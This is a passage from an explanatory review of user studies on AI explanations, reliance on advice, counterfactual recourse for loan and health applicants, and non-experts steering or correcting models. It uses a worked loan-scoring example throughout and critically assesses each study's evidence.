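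Deciding first is not enough to stop people from following wrong predictions. Everyone in the loan trial decided first, but people with explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the model's prediction differed. None of these experiments compared people who decided first with people who didn't, so they can't show how much it helps.

Making a first decision may also make people stubborn. In the three-step puzzle experiment, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9 per cent of the time when they were most confident. This pattern is useful only if people are more often right when they are more confident.

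Bo and colleagues measured three further remedies, in addition to having everyone answer first. One group saw a standing disclaimer that told them to verify the information. For another, the researchers highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. A third group got the argument without the answer and had to work out what it implied. These are the results for the law-school questions, again only for cases of initial disagreement:

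| Advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

(Here, resisting bad advice includes cases in which the person's own first answer was wrong too.)

The disclaimer did best, because people who saw it accepted slightly more good advice and resisted more bad advice. It was also the only remedy to significantly improve the researchers' combined measure, the rate of accepting good advice divided by the rate of accepting bad advice. But the researchers tested many outcomes, and this result only just reached significance (p = 0.04) and didn't recur in a second task, where people estimated the number of beans in a jar. No remedy significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers in either task. Bo and colleagues warn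 that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

The other two remedies mainly made people more wary of all advice, good or bad, though the drop in accepting good advice on the law-school questions could be due to chance. In the bean task, leaving out the final sum raised resistance to bad estimates from 15 to 43 per cent, but it also significantly lowered acceptance of good estimates, from 91 to 67 per cent. These figures count any move towards the advice as acceptance. People spent nearly twice as long on that advice, relative to the time they took on their own first answer. They also took longer with highlighted advice, and rated it as less accurate and less helpful.

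Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right when the user disagrees with it. Suppose a loan officer reacted to advice as people did on the law-school questions. If the model were right in half of their disagreements, the officer would make the right decision in 55 per cent of those cases with ordinary advice (half of 66 plus half of 44) and in 60.5 per cent with the answer left out. If the model were right in 80 per cent of the disagreements, ordinary advice would do better, at 61.6 per cent compared with 59 per cent. The two are equal when the model is right in about 70 per cent of disagreements.

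A bank could estimate that rate from its own records if it stored each officer's first decision, the model's prediction and whether the borrower repaid. It would know about repayment only for loans it had granted. It would also have to decide how to weigh defaults, which cost the bank money, against wrongful refusals, which mostly harm the applicant.

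## Can people act on the advice to get a different outcome?

A loan officer uses an explanation to judge a prediction, but a refused applicant wants to change the prediction. Karimi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes the result people need to reach but not how to reach it. Our applicant can learn from "Raise your income to 44,000" what the formula requires, but not how to earn the money, whether trying would leave them worse off, or whether they could then afford the loan.

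### Two meanings of "actionable"

Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a different prediction in future. In research on recourse, an explanation is actionable if it helps the person see what to change. Orgad and colleagues use the word more broadly. They call a finding about a model actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose other than explaining models. That person may be a developer repairing the model or a doctor deciding when to override it.

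Research findings can be rated on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation, which is how much evidence they have that the action does some good. The same scales can be used for advice to a loan applicant. "Improve your finances" is low on both. "Raise your income to 44,000" is concrete, and code can confirm that doing so changes the model's score, but this validates only the effect on the score. Stronger validation would come from applicants who followed the advice, got the loan and repaid it.

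Most studies of counterfactual methods don't test them with users. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a survey in which only 21 per cent of studies included any user evaluation, and 7 per cent compared different methods with users.

### Four conditions for good advice

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) proposes testing whether people follow a recommendation and whether following it improves their situation. These two tests break down into four conditions, and advice can meet some but not others.

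| Condition | Advice that fails it |
|---|---|
| It changes the model's output | "Build up some savings." The formula has no input for savings. |
| The person can do it | "Earn 44,000." The applicant has a child to look after and can't take on more shifts. |
| It does no harm | "Spread your debts over more years." Repayments fall from 16,000 to 15,000 a year, but the applicant pays more interest in total. |
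| It improves the real outcome | "Work overtime this year to reach 44,000." The overtime ends long before the loan does, and the applicant falls behind on repayments. |

The last three pieces of advice all meet the first condition. Spreading the debts, for example, lowers the debt share to 37.5 per cent and raises the score to 0. A program that searches only for changes leading to approval would accept any of them.

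The risk of harm is more obvious in medicine. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a diabetes model's counterfactual for an 80-year-old with a heart condition is to take up intensive running. Running might lower the predicted risk of diabetes, but it could seriously injure the patient.

Even the first condition may hold only for a while. Suppose our applicant takes a year to reach an income of 44,000, with a debt share still at 40 per cent. During that year, the bank changes its formula to subtract 0.85 points for each percentage point of debt share instead of 0.8. The score is now 22 − 34 + 10 = −2, the same as before the pay rise, and the bank refuses the application again.

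*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that methods for finding recourse usually assume that the model stays fixed and that nothing changes except through the applicant's own actions. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites research in which counterfactuals stopped working after the data shifted, and other research in which a counterfactual for one model failed on an equally good one. A bank could protect applicants by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. Without such a promise, a chatbot should present 44,000 as today's figure.

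### When correct advice doesn't suit the person

A model has no data on most of what matters to an applicant, such as childcare. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested the effects of counterfactuals that ignore such a factor. Its experiments involved no chatbot, but they show what a chatbot would need to correct.

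Participants acted as career advisers to students whose internship applications a model had rejected. Each student had a rating of 0 to 5 stars in each of four skills. Each course added one star, and advisers could choose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. The students were short of money, so they needed to reapply successfully and soon. Advisers earned a five-cent bonus for a successful two-semester plan and one cent for a three-semester plan.

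The advisers saw either a counterfactual, which showed improved ratings that would have got the student accepted, or a ranked list of the three most important skills, which didn't include the number of stars the student needed in each. Neither the model nor the explanations accounted for the timetable. In half the tasks, the student could finish the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different combination would have worked in two.

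These are the results for the 100 people in the main analysis, all of whom used both kinds of feedback:

| Result | Counterfactual | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that got the student accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed when the timetable suited the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed when it didn't | 2.90 | 2.47 |

The last two rows cover successful plans only. Each of these took two or three semesters, so the average of 2.90 with the counterfactual means that roughly nine in ten took three, compared with about half with the ranked list. Most people followed the counterfactual closely, even when it meant an extra semester for the student. People using the list had less guidance but thought about the timetable more often.

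In a later experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues showed two counterfactuals instead of one. This got more students accepted than the ranked list did, but the plans still took longer when the timetable conflicted with the advice. People's preferences were again a poor guide to what worked, since 74 per cent of participants in the main experiment preferred the counterfactual.

An applicant who can't work more hours is in a similar position, because they can't act on the advice "Earn 44,000". If they learned that debt lowered the score most, they could try to reduce it instead, but they wouldn't know that the target was 37.5 per cent. A chatbot could ask what the applicant can change and then search for a counterfactual within those limits, which would combine the flexibility of the list with an exact target.

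An earlier tool, GAM Coach, did something similar without a language model. Users stated which values were acceptable and how hard each input was to change. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, people in GAM Coach's user studies preferred the personalised plans to the default ones, but those studies mainly measured opinions.

### A chatbot for heart-disease risk

Bhattacharya and colleagues built a chatbot that combines counterfactuals with conversation. It explains a neural network that predicts a person's risk of cardiovascular disease from 17 facts about their health and habits. The conversation runs on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The design guidelines have four main steps for producing advice:

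1. A program called DiCE searches for changes that would lower the predicted risk. It may alter only inputs that a patient can change, such as body mass index, and must leave age alone.
2. Fixed rules block absurd results, such as advice to a young, overweight patient to exercise less.
3. A second language model acts as a judge. It receives the patient's details again and assesses whether the advice is practical for this person.
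4. The chatbot explains the advice and its reasons. If the patient says that a step is impossible, the chatbot offers another, and the patient can ask what a different change would do to the score.

Rerunning the neural network checks whether the advice changes the output, which is the first of the four conditions. The input limits and the conversation help make the advice feasible, and the rules and the judge guard against harm. But the researchers present these steps as guidelines and did not test the chatbot with any one of them removed, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

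None of the steps can show that following the advice would prevent heart disease. The network learned which people in a large US health dataset had the disease, and some of its inputs may be symptoms. One participant asked the chatbot how to reduce a patient's risk by improving their walking. Heart disease can make walking difficult, so improving a patient's walking might lower the predicted risk more than the actual risk. Under the guidelines, the language model also gives causal reasons for its recommendations, drawn partly from its general knowledge.

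The network's reported accuracy of 91.4 per cent isn't enough to answer the question either. If about 9 per cent of the people in the data had heart disease, a program that called everyone healthy would be about as accurate.

### What 34 people did with it

Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 34 adults, mostly from online heart-disease groups and a local Pilates studio. Their average age was 28. None had technical knowledge of AI, but all knew something about heart disease from a patient's point of view. After watching a tutorial, they played the part of patients from the dataset and did three tasks with the chatbot.

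| Task | Completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the main reason for the patient's risk score | 28 of 34 (82%) | 2 minutes |
| Find a way to lower the risk | 32 of 34 (94%) | 3 minutes |
| Find out what a particular change would do | 30 of 34 (88%) | 2 minutes |

Participants rated the advice as easy to understand, at 11.5 out of 15 on average, and praised its step-by-step instructions. The researchers found no invented or harmful statements in the conversations.

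People without AI training could use the chatbot to get advice quickly, but the study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the advice was better than a plain counterfactual would have been. Users could also change a patient's values on charts and watch the risk score change, so they could have done some of the task without the chatbot. The researchers call for a larger trial that compares counterfactuals with and without the chatbot.

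The tasks also provide little evidence about whether people can act on the advice. Only the second task involved finding a way to reduce the patient's risk, and someone playing a patient can accept advice such as "lose ten kilos" without having to follow it. Nobody checked afterwards whether the participants' own habits or health changed.

### Novices and experienced chatbot users

The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19 per cent higher on the tasks than the 14 who had little or no experience with them. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

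Experienced users also asked more follow-up questions than novices, who often just thanked the chatbot or agreed with it. Some experienced users tested the chatbot, including one who asked about ballpoint pens to see whether it would answer an irrelevant question. About 65 per cent of experienced users looked at the charts to check the advice, compared with 29 per cent of novices.

Those percentages represent 13 of 20 people and 4 of 14. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 8 per cent of the time, according to a standard test for small counts. The pattern is plausible, but this study alone doesn't establish it.

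Novices reported slightly more trust in the chatbot, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One said, "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it." Bhattacharya and colleagues take such comments as a sign that novices may rely on the chatbot too much, but they didn't measure overreliance.

The comparison also can't show that experience with chatbots caused the better scores, because it didn't account for other ways experienced users may differ from novices, such as education or general confidence with computers. A trial could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of novices some practice beforehand.

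In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Vereckey reports that financial advice from AI varies with the wording of the prompt, and that people's wording differs with their gender, financial literacy and familiarity with language models. Two applicants with identical finances could therefore get different plans from a loan chatbot.

Only 4 of the 34 participants in the main study of the heart-disease chatbot used its suggested questions, although people in an early test had asked for them. A loan chatbot could instead ask every applicant the same few questions before recommending anything, such as whether they can work more hours and whether their repayments will stay the same.

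### What people do after the conversation

People often report acting on a chatbot's suggestions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. More than 60 per cent did so even when the stakes were high. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, but instructing it to give actionable advice made no clear difference.

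At the follow-up, people who had received personal advice showed no greater gain in well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. The trial concerned general advice, not explanations of a prediction, but it shows that people can follow a recommendation without lasting benefit. If loan applicants are as willing to follow advice, a chatbot's bad advice will affect them too.

Two smaller trials compared an app with and without a language model and tracked what people did. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of a chatbot that analysed people's food diaries. One group received the results in ready-made sentences. A second group received the same messages reworded by Llama 3, a small open language model. A third group received the reworded messages and could also discuss their difficulties with a version of Llama trained for nutritional counselling.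 Eighty-one people completed the seven-week trial.

The researchers measured how far people were from their daily targets for calories and five nutrients. The gap for calories shrank by 3.3 percentage points in the counselling group and by 0.6 in the group that got ready-made sentences, but the difference could be due to chance. Only one of 18 comparisons between groups on diet was statistically significant, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance alone. In a separate test, raters had preferred the reworded messages about 65 per cent of the time, but the rewording didn't consistently improve people's diets.

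The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from a better chatbot. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The counselling model also had no access to the food diaries, and some participants found its advice too general. A loan chatbot would have the same weakness if it discussed debt without access to the applicant's repayment history.

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the other trial, tested an exercise app with 54 people over four weeks. Half had a language-model coach that helped them plan activities and adjusted the plans to their circumstances. The rest used the app without the coach. Both groups became more active, and the number of people who reached the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. People with the coach were not clearly more active than those without it, but they spent more than five times as long in the app, enjoyed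 exercise more and believed more strongly that it was doing them good.

Jörke and colleagues suggest that these changes in attitude might lead to more exercise later, but their four-week study was too short to test this, and they did not design it to establish differences between the groups. In both trials, the version without a language model already gave people goals and feedback, which makes the comparison demanding. It is also the right comparison for a bank that could print the counterfactual in its refusal letter instead of using a chatbot.

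A bank could run the equivalent trial on its own applicants. It would randomly split the people it refused into two groups. Both would get a letter with a counterfactual, and one group would also get access to a chatbot. Over the next year or two, the bank would record who tried to make a change, who reapplied, who got a loan and who kept up the repayments. It would also ask whether the attempt had left people worse off. The bank should calculate each group's approval rate from everyone in the group, including those who never reapplied. Otherwise, a chatbot that discouraged all but the strongest applicants from reapplying would appear to raise the approval rate.

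## Can non-experts use a chatbot to change the model itself?

A loan applicant who can't earn more or borrow less may object that the bank's formula is wrong. The bank is unlikely to let applicants change the formula, but it might accept corrections from loan officers, who know things about borrowers that the data doesn't show. Researchers call correcting a model in this way model steering. A chatbot could let people who can't program do this by turning their objections into precise changes to the model. They would then need to know whether each change did what they intended and what else it affected.

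### Five ways an objection can change a model

Suppose the bank derived its formula from records of past loans. An officer notices 100 past borrowers with an income of zero and says, "Those are blanks. Ignore them." The chatbot writes a filter that keeps only incomes above zero. Code then deletes the 100 records and calculates new weights from the rest. But if 20 of those borrowers really had no income, the new formula is based on no data about people like them. If the filter also removed such people from the test data, the reported accuracy wouldn't reflect the problem.

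An officer may instead want to remove an input, for example because "an old missed payment shouldn't count against anyone". The chatbot translates this into dropping clean history from the formula, and code gives everyone 7 points, the average people had received for it, to keep the average score at 8. The score of someone with an income of 46, a debt share of 35 and a missed payment rises from −5 to 2, so they get the loan. But the score of someone with an income of 44, a debt share of 37.5 and a clean record falls from 2 to −1, so they lose it. The officer will miss this loss if the chatbot reports only on people with missed payments. Constraining the input by making a clean record worth 5 points instead of 10 would halve both changes if the average score stayed the same.

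In a transparent model that adds up a separate curve for each input, an officer can redraw one curve. The loan formula is such a model, and its curve for debt is a straight line. An officer might say that debt above 40 per cent shouldn't count further, because most of those borrowers are students who will soon earn more. The chatbot would then flatten the line above 40, so debt could never take off more than 32 points. The score of a student with an income of 50, a debt share of 60 and a clean record would rise from −13 to 3. A pensioner with the same figures would get the same increase, because the formula has no input for age or occupation.

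If a language model makes the loan decisions, the officer can change its instructions through the chatbot. For example, if the officer says, "Go easier on the self-employed," the chatbot adds a sentence to the prompt, and the language model scores every application again. Scores may also change for applicants who aren't self-employed, and the officer can't tell from the new sentence which applicants those will be.

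The remaining route is to shift the language model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while it processes text. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, use the following calculation to change writing style. Code runs the model under contrasting descriptions, such as "cautious" and "lenient", and subtracts the average activity for one from the average for the other. This gives a direction, which code scales to a length of 1. At each step of a new run, it computes

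new activity = activity + strength × length of activity × direction

Suppose the model's activity is just two numbers, (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the direction is (1, 0). A strength of 0.4 adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the first number, giving (5, 4). A loan chatbot would translate an officer's request to "be less cautious" into a direction and a strength. The same direction might also make the model read the application less carefully, and the officer would see no warning of this in the numbers.

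### Corrections that helped on gender and hurt on age

Even changes meant to make a model fairer can have mixed effects. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) asked 58 lay people to correct a loan model with 49 inputs, using a dashboard instead of a chatbot. For 20 minutes, participants looked through as many of 1,000 applications as they liked and marked the model's decisions as fair or unfair. They could also change the weight of each input. The researchers then reversed the decisions marked unfair, added these cases to the training data and retrained the model.

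Retraining on everyone's corrections lowered the model's accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, from 66.6 to 65.0 per cent. Some loss is unsurprising, because a reversed outcome reflects someone's opinion about who should get a loan, not whether the borrower repaid.

Taka and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's corrections. One of their fairness measures, the average odds difference, takes the gap in approval rates between groups among people who would repay and the gap among people who wouldn't, then averages the two. When retraining used only the "unfair" labels, almost everyone's corrections narrowed the gap between men and women, but most people's corrections widened the gaps by age and marital status. Before retraining, the gap was 0.43 for age, 0.27 for marital status and 0.15 for gender.

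The result also depends on the measure. By a simpler measure that compares only approval rates, about a quarter of people made the gender gap worse.

The participants couldn't see any of this, because the researchers retrained the models afterwards. Many also cared about things that standard fairness measures do not cover. Of the 49 people who changed weights, 39 changed the weight for owning a car, cutting it by 63 per cent on average, and 28 changed the weight for gender. A chatbot could have asked them what they were trying to achieve, which would have helped the researchers choose a suitable measure.

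### Fifteen minutes to improve a diabetes model

Kulesza and colleagues introduced explanatory debugging in 2010, before today's chatbots, and published design principles for it in 2015. In this approach, the system explains how it reached a prediction, and the user explains any corrections back to it.

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to a model that predicts diabetes. Seventy nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy by changing its training data, and could retrain it as often as they liked. They could drop inputs or set limits on them by hand, for example to remove the many impossible zeros in the data. They could also have the software fix problems they chose from a list, such as outliers.

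The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three dashboards. One described the training data, including its quality and any extreme values. Another described the model, through its most important inputs and rules that approximated its decisions. The third combined the two. These are the shares of attempts that raised accuracy above its starting level of 80 per cent:

| Dashboard | Changes by hand | Automatic fixes |
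|---|---|---|
| Training data | 64% | 43% |
| Model | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 75% | 59% |

Sixteen of the 18 people with the combined dashboard improved the model, and their final accuracy was significantly higher than that of either other group. The paper gives success rates of 59 per cent for the data dashboard and 40 per cent for the model dashboard, but these fit the reported group sizes only if the two are swapped (16 of 27 people and 10 of 25), so one of the figures is probably mislabelled. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between those two groups.

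The combined dashboard also took the most effort to use, so people who found it too difficult may be missing from its results. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who didn't finish the tasks or the questions. If the three groups started out the same size, the combined group lost about 13 of its 31 members, while the others lost between 4 and 6 each.

The improvements may also be partly luck. Any increase in accuracy counted as a success, and the data covered only 768 patients. If the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing, which is common, one more correct prediction would have raised accuracy by 0.65 percentage points. Participants saw the accuracy after every attempt and kept their best result, so repeated attempts could produce a small gain by chance. A fairer test would measure the final model on patients who weren't used to choose it.

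People with the combined dashboard did not understand the model significantly better than the others or trust it more. In interviews with 30 other healthcare workers, 6 of the 10 who used the model dashboard worried that wrong changes to the data could lead to poor predictions.

*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) reports that the wider programme involved 174 healthcare experts in three studies, which leaves 74 for the third. It also reports that people with more healthcare experience were more confident and more effective when they changed the data by hand. None of the three studies provides evidence about chat. The EXMOS researchers expected a conversation to take less effort than adjusting the data by hand, but left this for future work.

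### Changing scores by chat

No randomised trial seems to have tested whether non-experts can improve a predictive model by talking to a chatbot. The closest work concerns language models that score texts, such as job applications or essays. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) began with a simple chatbot that rewrote the scoring prompt after each objection and rescored everything. Twelve people who had used language models as graders at work tried it. One wanted a local change, but the chatbot rescored every record. Another said "the changes seem random".

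The researchers then built a system called Attune, which handles objections differently:

1. A language model compares pairs of records, such as two injured patients, and gives reasons for ranking one above the other.
2. Code finds the scores that contradict as few of these comparisons as possible, and the system summarises them as criteria and rules.
3. The user objects in ordinary words, for example that only unresponsive patients should get the highest severity score of 4.
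4. The chatbot proposes a plan, which is to give every unresponsive patient a 4 and keep everyone else between 1 and 3.
5. If the user approves, code recalculates the scores with the plan as a fixed constraint and shows which ones changed.

The constraint guarantees that the scores follow the plan, but the language model may not have correctly identified which patients were unresponsive, and the user's rule may be a bad one.

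Chopra and colleagues gave the same feedback to Attune and to a program that automatically improves a scoring prompt. Attune was more accurate in every test, but on injury severity it was already ahead before any feedback, with 60 per cent accuracy against the prompt's 36. Written rules raised these figures to 86 and 78 per cent, a larger gain for the prompt. On essays, the rules added 40 percentage points to Attune's accuracy and 29 to the prompt's. The feedback came from the datasets' correct answers and guidelines, so these results don't show how well Attune works with users' own objections.

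Eight specialists in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation also tried Attune. They rated their control over the scores at 4 out of 5 on average, and one said that the plan made changes feel predictable. The study had no comparison group. Each specialist scored three to eight records to check whether later changes brought the system's scores closer to their own. That is too few records to catch many side effects. If a new rule gave the wrong score to one record in 20, a random sample of eight would include such a record only about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸).

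### Instructions or internal activity?

In tests so far, rewording a prompt has worked better than changing a model's internal activity. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two small language models bring a given concept into their answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which means further training of the model. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying internal activity, performed much worse. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept.

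Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later got better results with sparse autoencoders. They labelled the features by matching them to topics that people had assigned to online posts, and adjusted the strength of each feature separately. This method performed nearly as well as fine-tuning but worse than prompting. They note that the comparison with prompting may seem unfair, since developers train language models to follow instructions.

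The tests in both papers involved writing about a topic such as baseball, so they don't show which method would best correct a loan decision. Orgad and colleagues also point out that most methods for changing a model's internal activity need direct access to its internals, which companies usually withhold for their strongest models.

Prompting can still take users a lot of effort. In DimSteer, people adjust a text with sliders instead. The system generates 30 versions of the text, finds up to three main ways the model's activity differs among them, and turns each into a slider with a label such as "formality". Sixteen regular users of AI writing tools revised texts both with the sliders and by chat, and half started with each method. Tasks took 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 by chat. Median effort was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 6 with chat, and people felt equally successful with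 both.

Fifteen of the 16 writers said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. A loan officer might recognise a useful correction in a list without being able to name it. But the writers were lukewarm about whether each slider changed only what its label described, giving a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. An unintended change could matter far more in a loan decision than in a paragraph about a thunderstorm. Mallavarapu and Gu also relied on the writers' own judgement of whether the revisions had succeeded.

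Chat may be most useful when another control fails. In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), 14 people used chatbots that adapted to their preferences by changing the model's internal activity. Those who disliked the result got what they wanted, such as more luxurious options, by typing a request.

### Looking inside a language model without training

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) connects a chatbot to four existing research tools that help users find problems in a language model, the first step towards correcting its internal activity. A user can upload a model and ask whether its answers show gender bias. One of the tools then runs the model on a set of test prompts and scores the replies, and the chatbot explains the scores. This can reveal a bias, but KnowThyself cannot correct it. The paper is a demonstration and reports no user tests.

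*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) avoids chat because a finished reply hides the process that produced it. The tool displays a language model's activity as a grid of words, with a column for each stage of processing. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answers "Rome". If the user copies one cell into this grid from the grid for a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changes to "Paris", which shows that the copied activity was enough to change the city. The change lasts for only one run, so people can use PatchLens to learn how a model works but not to alter it permanently.

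In a randomised study of 61 people without AI training, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool. On a 13-question test afterwards, PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.7. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, which doesn't show which tool teaches better but rules out a large advantage for PatchLens. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally.

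But they were much more willing to experiment. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Many kept the form of a tutorial question and filled in their own content. A steering chatbot could encourage users to do the same by supplying sample tests, such as "Would this decision change if the applicant were older?"

### What a trial should test

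A trial could randomly assign loan officers to a chatbot or to a dashboard that allows the same changes. A random half of the officers using each tool would have four safeguards. The researchers would put a known error into the model, such as blank incomes recorded as zero, so that a good correction exists. They would measure accuracy and approval rates for each group of applicants, using applications that no officer had seen while making changes.

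One safeguard is to show users the effects of a change before they make it. Before removing clean history from the formula, the officer would see how many past applicants would gain a loan and how many would lose one, including those with clean records. In a second study, Taka and colleagues gave 66 people a similar display, with charts of accuracy and two fairness measures that changed as the model retrained. The EXMOS researchers also recommend a warning when a change would remove much of the training data.

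The chatbot should also check a new rule on cases it didn't use to write the rule. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from experts' corrections. If there are at least six different corrected values, the system sets aside 30 per cent of them and writes the rule from the rest. It accepts the rule only if it matches at least 90 per cent of the values in each group. With ten different corrected values, the system would write the rule from seven and test it on three, and the rule would have to get all ten right. This check catches a rule that only memorises the corrections, but it doesn't catch one that repeats an officer's mistake.

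Officers also need a way to undo changes. EXMOS let people return to the original settings, following guidelines from Kulesza and colleagues. Three of the 30 people interviewed wanted a full history that let them restore any earlier version. Undoing a change restores the formula but doesn't reopen applications that the bank refused in the meantime. The bank should record which version it used for each decision so that it can reconsider those applications.

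Finally, an expert could review each change before it takes effect. Four of the 30 healthcare workers suggested group decisions or approval by colleagues. But a reviewer who reads only the chatbot's account of a change may accept it because it sounds reasonable, as people often do with explanations of single predictions. The researchers could test this by mixing harmful changes in with the officers' proposals and counting how many harmful and how many useful changes each reviewer rejects.
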